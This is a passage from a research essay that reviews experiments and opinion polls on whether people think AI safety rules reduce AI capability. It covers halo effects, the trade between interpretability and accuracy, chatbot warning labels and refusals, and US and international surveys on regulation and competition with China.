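The main finding has survived a much larger test. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publicly registering their plans. They used the same texts and measured how much people changed the rating that the text did not discuss:

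| What the text said | Rating it did not discuss | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Safety information again made the technologies seem more beneficial. The exception was information about low benefits, which should have made the technologies seem riskier but did not. If the same is true of AI, telling voters that safety rules will make AI less useful should not make them think it is more dangerous.

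The reason safety information raises perceived benefits is less certain. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment proved that feelings cause the link. People might understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and so give the same answer twice. Both experiments also asked about benefit, not performance. Someone could show a halo by rating regulated nuclear power as better for society, and still believe that regulation makes each reactor slower to build.

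Halo inference also makes it harder to compare supporters and opponents of regulation. People who dislike AI tend to see it as both dangerous and useless. They expect a rule to improve safety a lot and have little reason to care about lost capability, so industry warnings about that loss should have little effect on them. AI enthusiasts tend to see little danger in AI and much capability to lose. A survey might then find that enthusiasts worry more about lost capability and support rules less, even if their liking for AI causes both attitudes.

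### Choosing between an accurate AI and an understandable one

In an early paper, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked people directly to trade interpretability against accuracy. They ran seven studies with 2,475 people in total. An AI system is interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions. This matters for safety because it can help people notice when a system decides for bad reasons.

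People valued interpretability when they didn't have to give up accuracy for it. Researchers asked how important it was for an AI to be interpretable even if it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important", a representative sample of 258 Americans gave an average rating of 3.70 across a wide range of uses of AI, and 246 Britons gave 3.68. In another study, 261 Americans rated the importance of interpretability for systems with accuracy between 60% and 90%. Their ratings were only slightly lower for the more accurate systems, and the average never fell below 3.72.

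Nussberger and colleagues then asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider, which ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to the reverse. Participants did this for five uses of AI, including allocating vaccines and hiring staff. The average answer slightly favored accuracy, both among 112 online participants and in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. In both studies, it was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, judging by the reported test statistics.

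People considered interpretability more important when a decision had serious consequences, but they were also more willing to sacrifice it for accuracy. High stakes apparently made them want more of both, especially accuracy. The shift toward accuracy was tiny in the larger study, at 0.06 standard deviations.

People who chose the more accurate AI may have done so because it seemed safer, since an AI that allocates vaccines can kill people by making mistakes. The instructions defined a more accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made accuracy more attractive. These choices therefore do not clearly show that the public puts capability ahead of safety.

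The study also did not measure whether people believe that interpretability reduces accuracy, because the slider imposed that tradeoff on everyone. In the model of support, it measured only the weights people put on the two goals.

### Warning labels, refusals and certificates

More recent experiments have measured how people react to safety measures on chatbots. The most relevant are warning labels, although they alert users to a danger instead of assuring them that there is none, as a safety certificate would. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. They saw either no label, a label saying only that they were talking to an AI, or a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its effects.

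Both sycophancy warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's performance, by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 54% of people who saw a warning trusted the chatbot's performance less than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Moral trust fell a little more, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. The plain AI label had no significant effect on any of the perceptions measured, and even the stronger warnings had limited influence on whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

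These results fit halo inference, since a warning about a danger made the chatbot seem less competent. But sycophancy also hurts performance, because an adviser who always agrees gives bad advice, so participants could have lowered their ratings because they understood the warning. A warning that the chatbot might leak personal data would be a better test, since a leak doesn't affect the quality of advice.

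Refusals have a larger effect on how people rate a chatbot. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful. The researchers gave each participant a motive for the request, such as finding jokes for a coffee-table book or to offend people. The chatbot then refused outright, refused with a reason, suggested something else, gave a vague partial answer, or complied fully.

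Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Among the safer responses, they preferred the partial answer, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The partial answer gave general information but no actionable details, and didn't say that the chatbot was withholding anything. People may therefore mind a safety measure less when they don't notice it. But the partial answer also gave them more information than a refusal, which could explain the result equally well.

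Zheng and colleagues measured helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again, but not how capable people thought it was. A user can find a refusal unhelpful and still assume that the chatbot knows the answer. The participants also did not have to guess that safety made the chatbot less useful, because they had just asked it for something and failed to get it.

Certificates also raise the question of whether people trust their issuer. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes interviews in which most comments about trust in AI labels were positive and many interviewees wanted a central body to issue the labels. One interviewee distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label to indicate a model's performance. Interviewees also made 20 skeptical remarks about AI and eight about regulation. A government certificate could convince people skeptical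 of regulation that officials had interfered with the product, or give people skeptical of AI their first reason to try an AI product. The interviews did not test either reaction.

### From products to laws

None of these experiments told people that an AI was safe and then asked how capable they thought it was, so neither account has direct support in the case of AI. The evidence from other technologies is stronger for halo inference. A large replication found that safety information raised perceived benefit by about three quarters of a point on a ten-point scale, while the compensatory effect almost disappeared in the largest test of sustainable products.

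The two accounts may also apply to different situations. Finucane and colleagues asked about one technology at a time, while Chernev, in his early experiments, asked people to compare rival products. People may therefore think that making AI safer makes it better when they consider AI as a whole, but suspect that a safe model performs worse when they compare it with a rival at the same price.

Shoppers can compare a sustainable detergent with a conventional one, but a national testing requirement applies to every American laboratory, so voters have no untested American model to compare with the tested ones. This should weaken compensatory inference. When Sacks and Cruz argue about China, they restore the comparison by setting a regulated American model against an unregulated Chinese one. They may therefore find it easier to convince people that rules will make the country lose its lead than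 that rules make AI worse in general.

Safety also overlaps with performance more than sustainability does. A tire can be made from greener materials without changing its grip, but an AI agent that never deletes its user's files by mistake is both safer and better at its job. So the experiments on green products probably overstate how much people expect ordinary safety improvements to reduce performance. They may be a better guide to beliefs about safeguards whose benefits users never notice, such as tests of whether a model would try to escape human control.

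A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show randomly assigned groups the same description of an AI model, with or without a statement that it had passed a safety test, and ask how well it would write code or diagnose an illness. They could also show some participants a competing model and tell others that the law had required the test. If participants rated the model that passed as weaker only when they saw a competitor, both accounts would be partly right. If they rated it as weaker only when the law required the test, distrust of government would be the more likely cause.

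Even that experiment would test only the belief that safety makes AI perform worse. People can correct a mistaken guess about performance by using the product, as buyers of green detergent may have done. They can't check claims that a rule slows AI development or lowers a country's rank in AI this way, because nobody can try the AI that would have existed without the rule.

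## Polls on what people think rules cost and how much leading matters

Asking people directly is the simplest way to learn how many think safety rules slow AI or help China. A pollster could ask, "If the government required companies to test advanced AI before release, would American AI become more capable, less capable, or neither?" Similar questions could cover the speed of development and the country's position relative to China. Each would need a "not sure" option, because many people have never considered the matter.

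Pollsters have asked whether governments regulate AI too much, whether strict rules are riskier than weak ones, and how important it is to lead the world in AI. But none of the polls below reports how many people think safety requirements make AI less capable, so any estimate of how much that belief reduces overall public support for regulation is partly guesswork.

### The closest questions

In March 2026, Napolitan News Service asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure (*39% Say AI is Good for America*).

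The 33% who named strict rules as the bigger risk probably accept that such rules could help China, but many of the 43% who named limited regulation may accept it too. Ben, the invented respondent who expects a large loss of capability and wants the rule anyway, would name limited regulation, and so would Ana, who expects no loss. So 33% looks like a minimum for the share of people who hold the belief, though an uncertain one. A voter who distrusts government could choose the strict-rules answer without thinking about China, and because that answer uses the word "might", people can agree with it even if they consider the outcome unlikely.

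The figures are much higher when pollsters ask people to judge an argument. In the Program for Public Consultation survey, majorities found the argument that caution hurts innovation convincing. Neither poll measured the belief itself, and together their results are consistent with anywhere from a third of the public to well over half holding it.

Many people may have no firm view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,300 adults from a probability panel, which asked across two waves what effect AI would have on 13 areas of American life over the next ten years. For competition with China, 30% were not sure, the highest share for any area, compared with 7% for jobs. Even among heavy users of AI, 27% were unsure about China.

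Another 43% expected a negative effect on competition with China, and only 5% expected a positive one. These answers are hard to interpret because "negative" could mean that the United States will fall behind or that the rivalry will become more dangerous, and because the question did not mention regulation.

The Annenberg survey also asked whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 68% answered too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. The 8% is far below Napolitan's 33%, but Napolitan asked about strict rules that do not yet exist, while Annenberg asked about what the US government had done so far, which is not much. A sizable share of Americans are probably content with today's rules but fear that strict ones would help China. Their support for a new law would depend on how strict they thought it was.

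### How many Americans want to lead

Pollsters have asked about leadership much more directly. In spring 2025, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, at 38% and 72%. RAND paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

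RAND concluded that the public gave "a resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win the AI race. That is too strong, because it counts scores as low as 6, one step above the middle of the scale. The share who consider winning "crucial" is 56% if only scores of 8 or more count, and 44% if only 9 and 10 count.

Respondents rated leading in AI as less important when they chose from words instead of numbers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Pew's 43% is close to the 44% who answered 9 or 10 in RAND's poll, so the two polls may disagree less than their headlines suggest. However, "very important" has no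 exact numerical equivalent, and opinion could have shifted in the year between the polls.

Neither poll shows how leadership compares with safety, but a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, had people rate both on the same scale. It asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did of competing with China.

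This is the best evidence that more Americans put a high weight on control than on capability or leading. But respondents were rating priorities for the government. Someone who loves new technology might rate innovation low because companies will pursue it without help, and rate human control high because companies won't pursue that on their own. That person would look indifferent to lost capability but could be quite upset by it.

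A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign found a similar order. Semafor reported that support for AI guardrails and copyright protection was more widespread than the belief that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign had an obvious interest in the result, because it is a coalition of creative organizations whose members include actors, musicians and writers, and AI threatens many of their jobs. Its poll also combined safety with copyright, which has nothing to do with keeping advanced AI under control. The poll would be weak evidence on its own, but the AP-NORC poll had no such sponsor and found a similar result.

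### Why wanting the lead is different from fearing for it

RAND's researchers took their results as a sign that the public agreed with the White House. The public may agree that leading is important, but RAND's two leadership questions did not cover the White House's other claim, that regulation endangers the lead. A voter can rate the importance of American leadership a 10 and still think that a testing requirement would not harm the country's lead, or would even protect it by preventing a disaster.

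In the model of support, a believed threat to the lead lowers support only among people who value the lead. Suppose a third of Americans believed that safety rules would make the country lose its lead. Anywhere from none to all of that third could be among the 43% who strongly value leadership in Pew's poll. If the two attitudes were unrelated, 14% of the public would hold both, and 29% would value the lead without thinking that rules threaten it. Those 29% are the people an advertisement about China could persuade. A poll with questions only about leadership can't distinguish them from the 14%.

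Sacks and Amodei both describe an American lead of some months, but only 12% of people in Pew's survey thought the United States was ahead in developing AI. Another 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% called the two countries about equal, and a third were not sure. A warning that rules would "lose the lead" makes little sense to people who think the country has already lost it. They might conclude that the United States must avoid any further delay, or that the race is no longer a good reason to take risks, but Pew did not ask which.

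People also value the lead for different reasons. RAND found that respondents more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important, after adjusting for sex, education and age, but familiarity made no difference to how much they worried about China leading. RAND attributes this to many people wanting American strength in AI for the opportunities the technology offers, while worry about China comes from a wider view of the rivalry. If so, an international agreement that slowed both countries equally should bother AI enthusiasts more than people worried about China, because it would delay better AI without changing the gap with China.

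If valuing the lead made people oppose regulation, the groups that value it most should want regulation least. Pew and Annenberg polled within a few weeks of each other in summer 2026, so their results allow a rough check:

| Group | Leading is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Government has done too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center) |
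|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34% | 80% | 8% |
| Republicans | 54% | 58% | 9% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 74% | 9% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 64% | 12% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 67% | 5% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 70% | 6% |

The differences between parties fit the prediction, at least in the first two columns, but the differences between age groups do not. People over 65 are more than twice as likely as people under 30 to value the lead highly, yet about the same share want more regulation. The four-point difference in their support for regulation could easily be chance, since Annenberg's survey had only 200 to 300 people in each of these groups. The gap between the parties may therefore come from something other than how much people value leading, such as trust in government or loyalty to a president who opposes slowing down. However, group averages can hide differences between individuals, so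 a proper test would need to ask the same people both questions in one survey.

In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked the same voters about strict AI rules and about the American lead over China. Its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 65% thought trying to preserve the lead was worthwhile, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. Strict rules were preferred by 62%, even if they slowed innovation, so at least 27% of voters must have wanted both, and the true overlap is probably larger. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that voters were divided on whether current policies were good at maintaining the lead.

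Republicans may be more receptive to the argument about China, since more of them already care about the outcome. Two polls that asked about regulation and China in a single question disagree on this. Swartz reports that when Change Research asked voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules and potentially ceding the lead to China, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, although more Republicans wanted it than opposed it. In Napolitan's poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats considered limited regulation the bigger risk. The six-point gap could be chance in a poll of that size, but the result doesn't support the idea that Republicans, unlike Democrats, think strict rules help China.

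Many Americans might even welcome slower development. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought that AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast". People who gave that answer may see delay as a benefit of a rule, though they could still object if only American companies had to slow down. Labow also reports that the parties gave similar ratings to human control and innovation, but differed more on competition with other countries.

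Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who discussed that poll's subject with the Associated Press, rejected the race with China as a reason for anything. She did not see why the country should reason, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it". Even if she believed that China would gain from American rules, that might not change her mind.

### Other countries

The widest comparison comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, as Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) explains. They asked people whether there was too much regulation of AI:

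| | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Emerging economies | 38% | 32% | 30% |

Majorities agreed in only four countries: India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

People in emerging economies were also more likely to expect benefits from AI (90%, against 79% in advanced economies), so they may have been more inclined to resent anything that held it back. But more of them thought that existing laws and safeguards were sufficient (55% against 37%). People who already feel safe may see further rules as pointless without believing that those rules reduce capability.

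People can say there is too much AI regulation and still think some is needed. In the United Arab Emirates, 57% of respondents said AI regulation was needed and more than half said there was too much of it, so at least 7% must have held both views. They may have wanted different rules, or the same rules with less paperwork.

One finding in the study counts against the idea that most people think regulation holds AI back. Those who considered existing rules adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67) and somewhat more likely to use it (0.45). This could be because good rules encourage adoption, as *Regulate or Compete?* argued, or because people who like AI are satisfied with everything about it, including its regulation.

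AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. It asked which aspects of life AI regulation should protect and let respondents choose three. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being came second in four countries, while national security came second in Denmark and the Netherlands.

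Technological innovation was also a common choice, especially in Japan, South Africa and the United States. Those respondents apparently thought regulation could protect innovation, which is nearly the opposite of believing that rules reduce capability. Or they may have meant that regulators should leave innovation alone. People in all six countries opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions, but they wanted regulation only for high-risk systems. Those views would make sense for people who think rules reduce capability and accept that only where the danger is greatest, though AlgoSoc did not report asking about this belief. Many respondents were ambivalent.

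Some polls don't list the belief that safety rules hold AI back as a possible answer. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,003 people in Germany by Bitkom, the trade association of the country's digital industry. Asked about their worries about AI, 50% named too few rules and controls, which tied with misinformation for first place. The published list has no entry for too many rules. Bias against the industry is an unlikely reason for the omission, since Bitkom's members would presumably have liked to see that entry. Respondents also cared about Germany's position: 72% thought the country depended too heavily on the United States for AI, and 67% would have liked to use a German model.

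European polls show the same mix of goals on a larger scale. The European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, ran a survey in early 2026 in which 80% wanted AI carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if that placed certain constraints on developers (*Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans*, 2026). Only 15% preferred development without restrictions, according to the health technology site HTN. Every rule constrains developers in some way, so people could agree to "certain constraints" whether or not they expected worse or later AI. In the same survey, 80% also thought it important to make the EU a global leader in technological infrastructure, according to Woman Digital's summary, *Digital Decade 2026*. If everyone answered both questions, at least 60% wanted both the rules and the leadership.

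A YouGov poll in seven EU countries gives a closer measure of how people think a regulated industry is doing. Pereira and Yilmaz (2025), in *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations*, report that people tended to consider European technology companies competitive with American ones but inferior to Chinese ones. The share who saw them as competitive with American firms was highest in Spain and the Netherlands, at 43% in each. Spain also had the largest share who put effective regulation ahead of free development, at 73%, and half of Spaniards expected AI to help Europe's economic growth, compared with only 22% of people in France.

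Spaniards, then, do not seem to have concluded that strict rules and a strong AI industry are incompatible, but they may not have connected the two subjects at all. The EU has had a major AI law since 2024, but many Europeans may not know about it. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a survey from the TÜV Association, which represents testing and inspection companies and wanted the law implemented quickly. People who have never heard of the law can still believe that rules slow AI down, but they did not learn this by watching the law's effects.

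## Polls that ask people to choose between safety and speed

In a forced-choice question, respondents must pick one of two goals, often with a drawback introduced by the words "even if". American pollsters have asked at least six such questions about AI safety and AI progress since March 2025. More respondents chose safety than progress every time, by three to one or more in at least five of the questions.

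In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, the largest majority in these polls. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% favored safety in a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on American technological competitiveness. Fox News has asked two versions of the question. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes the one that mentions China, and Fox News (2026) published the one about innovation. Change Research first asked about the competitiveness of American companies. A year later, it asked about losing the lead to China, as Swartz describes.

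| Reported by | Sponsor and date | Sample | Safety option | Speed option | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters, found through online ads and text messages | Strict rules to make AI "safe and fair", even if innovation slows and American companies become less competitive | Fewer rules, so the country can innovate and compete, even if AI risks grow | 62% to 20% |
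| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and SCSP, April–May 2025 | Nationally representative sample of adults | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if capabilities develop more slowly | Develop capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing the rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara | Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | A careful approach, to manage potential risks | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
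| Swartz | Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead potentially goes to China | Protecting the American lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News | Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | Put the public interest first, even if innovation slows | Put innovation first, even if the public faces more risk | 80% to 19% |
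| Quinnipiac University Poll | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if development slows | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarizes the survey's findings on AI use, trust and training, but gives no new result for the choice between rules and speed. Trust in AI stayed low and barely changed, which is a small reason to expect that views on that choice also changed little, because people who wanted speed were more likely to trust AI in 2025. Vigers and Lall found that 56% of them trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 30% of people who wanted rules.

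Most people who trusted AI still wanted the rules, outnumbering those who preferred speed by almost five to one. People who trusted AI and wanted rules made up 24% of all adults (30% of the 80% who wanted rules), while people who trusted AI and preferred speed made up 5% (56% of the 9% who preferred speed).

### Why the percentages differ

Pollsters differ in how they treat undecided people. Fox News's interviewers pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one, and almost nobody stayed undecided. Change Research offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% of its voters chose neither side. Among people who did take a side, 76% chose safety in Change Research's first poll, 81% in Fox News's second, 90% in Gallup's and 91% in Quinnipiac's. Gallup and Fox News both reported that 80% of all respondents chose safety, but Fox News found twice as many who chose speed.

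Change Research and Gallup polled within about two months of each other in spring 2025, so timing probably doesn't explain much of the gap between their results. Change Research sampled voters and Gallup sampled all adults, but their questions differed more than their samples. Change Research asked about strict rules, whereas Gallup asked whether the government should *maintain* rules, which someone content with the light rules of 2025 could easily support.

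In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about AI regulation without mentioning a trade-off. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. The first two groups, who did not want less regulation, total 91%, almost the same as Gallup's 90%. Gallup's question therefore seems to measure opposition to deregulation more than demand for new laws. This distinction matters most for Republicans, because 79% of them chose to maintain rules in Gallup's poll, but only 53% told Annenberg that the government had done too little.

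The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about federal oversight in eight ways in a single survey, which keeps the date and the source of respondents the same. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results for 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June 2026:

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
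| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

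Support varied by 19 points, partly because the polls asked about different policies and offered different alternatives. Few voters chose no regulation, which would have left users solely responsible for illegal activity, but nearly three times as many chose voluntary review. More than two-thirds of these voters preferred a review like the one for new drugs, so Sacks's warning against "an FDA for AI" might not frighten many people.

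The alternative affected support even more for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, to last until research proves it safe. Of the voters the institute polled, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, and 21% chose it over mandatory standards. A voter who liked standards best and no regulation least could consistently give both answers.

The same effect could explain a large gap between two other polls. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose among four positions on how fast American AI companies should move. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause may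 prefer a slowdown when offered one.

Few people seem to be firmly opposed to safety measures. Gallup and Quinnipiac each found that 9% favored speed, close to the 8% who told Annenberg that there was too much regulation and the 8% in Labow's account of the AP-NORC poll who thought AI was developing too slowly, though these may not all be the same people. When pollsters made the alternative to safety measures sound more reasonable, by including a voluntary review or a chance to compete globally, its share rose to around 20%.

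### When the cost is losing to China

Roughly 80% of voters chose the cautious option in both Fox News polls, in December, when speed was described as staying ahead of countries like China, and in May, when it was described as innovation. The same Democratic and Republican polling firms ran both polls and sampled voters in the same way, so comparing the results is a rough test of whether naming China reduces support for safety among people who care about the race but not among others.

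The age pattern reversed between the two polls, however. In May, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest first, compared with 66% of voters under 30 (Fox News, 2026). In December, Balara found that younger voters were more likely to favor a slower pace, while older voters were more likely to favor forging ahead. Men and Republicans also leaned further toward speed in that poll than women and Democrats did.

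Those differences match how important people think it is for the United States to lead in AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 50% of men and 36% of women considered this extremely or very important, and older people and Republicans also valued it more than younger people and Democrats. Naming China may therefore push older voters toward speed and younger ones away from it, leaving the overall result unchanged. Younger voters might accept some risk to get better AI but not to beat China.

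This evidence has limits. The December question offered a "careful approach", which is not necessarily regulation, and mentioned no downside to it. Anthropic also announced Mythos during the five months between the polls. Fox News publishes results for groups as small as 100 people, which have a margin of error of about 10 points, but the 22-point age gap in May is too large to be due to chance.

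Change Research's two polls fit the idea that the China argument works better on Republicans. The published summary of its first question mentions only slower innovation, but the questionnaire also had voters accept that American companies would become less competitive. The question came right after one about policies to slow China's AI, so many voters probably had the rivalry with China in mind, but a majority of Republicans still chose strict rules.

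Swartz reports that in an April 2026 poll whose question mentioned China, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though not necessarily a majority. Republican support may have fallen, but the question's wording is only one possible cause. By then Trump, Cruz and Sacks had publicly argued that regulation would make the country lose its lead, and Republicans may have adopted their view.

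Support for caution was lowest in the Napolitan News Service poll, which asked whether limited or strict regulation was the bigger risk. Among people who took a side, 57% named limited regulation. Mentioning China can't by itself explain the low figure, because the Fox News poll also mentioned China and found about 80% on the cautious side.

Napolitan's question also described the danger of strict rules, a world led by China, but not the danger of limited rules. Most "even if" questions do the opposite, describing a benefit of safety, such as protecting the public, and only a vague slowdown as the drawback. Napolitan also asked people which risk was bigger, not which policy they preferred. Someone could think losing to China would be worse than an AI accident and still want rules, if they thought the rules were unlikely to make the country lose its lead.

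In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a plurality of Americans considered Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. In its advice on using this result, the project says the threat of China can "soften support" for restrictions. It also concedes that rapid development remains a minority position.

Safety advocates can also appeal to national security. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing, and 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI. A Republican who worries about China may therefore support a rule described as protection from an adversary but oppose one described as a burden on American companies.

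None of these polls randomly split its sample and asked each half the same question with a different cost, slower development for one and a Chinese lead for the other. That would be the simplest way to measure how much the mention of China matters. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but the poll did not ask them to rank that goal against safety. At least 55% must have wanted both the lead and the independent standards.

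### What the questions take for granted

An "even if" question includes the slowdown in its wording, so Ana and Ben, the two invented respondents, both answer "safety" although they expect very different losses. Some people may not assume the slowdown even while answering. "Even if it slows innovation" does not assert that a rule *will* slow innovation, so a respondent who doubts it can agree without expecting to give anything up. "Even though it will delay new models by four months" would be harder to dismiss.

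The questions usually also assume that regulation would make AI safer. Choosing speed meant accepting more risk to the public in Fox News's question and more AI risk in Change Research's. An opponent of regulation who thinks the rules would produce paperwork and no safety has no good answer to choose. They may pick safety because they want it, and the pollster will count them as a supporter of rules they would vote against.

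The questions also don't specify the length of the delay. Projected delays from actual proposals range from days to about five months, but a respondent who hears "slows development" could imagine anything from a few days to ten years. Someone who would accept six weeks might refuse two years. Pollsters could find the length at which support drops by randomly assigning respondents different delays, but they can't learn it from a single question with no number.

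Most of the questions don't name a rule either. Vigers and Lall say Gallup's poll did not explore which rules people wanted to keep. Fox News asked what "AI regulation" should prioritize, which assumes that some regulation exists and leaves open whether there should be more. Quinnipiac's question was more specific, but it included the word "independent," which is appealing. In Gallup's poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies to do it themselves.

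Quinnipiac's 86% is therefore better evidence of support for a law like the FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent organizations, than for the MONITOR Act, under which developers would need approval before release. It is also little evidence of support for purely voluntary safeguards, because the question was about a requirement.

"Safety" and "the public interest" can cover almost anything people dislike about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose first concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A person with that concern could sensibly choose the public interest over innovation in Fox News's poll without having a view on whether laboratories can control their models. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm,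 and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

Polls about control over AI tend to leave out the tradeoffs. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% thought Congress should make sure that someone addresses the risk of losing control. Both were statements to agree or disagree with, and voters had little reason to object to an off switch with no stated drawback. A third statement, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, came closer to a real tradeoff because it could mean a very long delay. 82% agreed, but the statement did not make the delay explicit, so some of those voters may not have thought of it.

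Conjoint experiments, which vary the features of a proposed rule, are less prone to several of these problems, but they still can't show whether people care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote.

### Why the majority is still hard to dismiss

Defenders of these polls can reply that more respondents consistently choose safety than speed. They did so in March 2025 and in September 2026, in live telephone interviews and on web panels, among all adults and among registered voters. Sponsors' interests don't explain the pattern. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute favor strong rules, but SCSP exists to promote American competitiveness, and its poll with Gallup found one of the largest majorities for safety. TIME reported that an earlier AI Policy Institute poll found similar skepticism in both parties about racing China without rules.

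Party differences are small by American standards. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents chose rules. In Fox News's poll, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards.

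Similar results across several polls are good evidence against a fluke sample or a biased sponsor, but weaker evidence against a flaw that the questions share, because polls that all weigh an attractive goal against a vague loss will be biased in the same direction. The results also don't establish a trend. Quinnipiac's 86% is far above the 62% Change Research found 18 months earlier, but Gallup had already found 80% in spring 2025, so different wording could account for most of the apparent rise.

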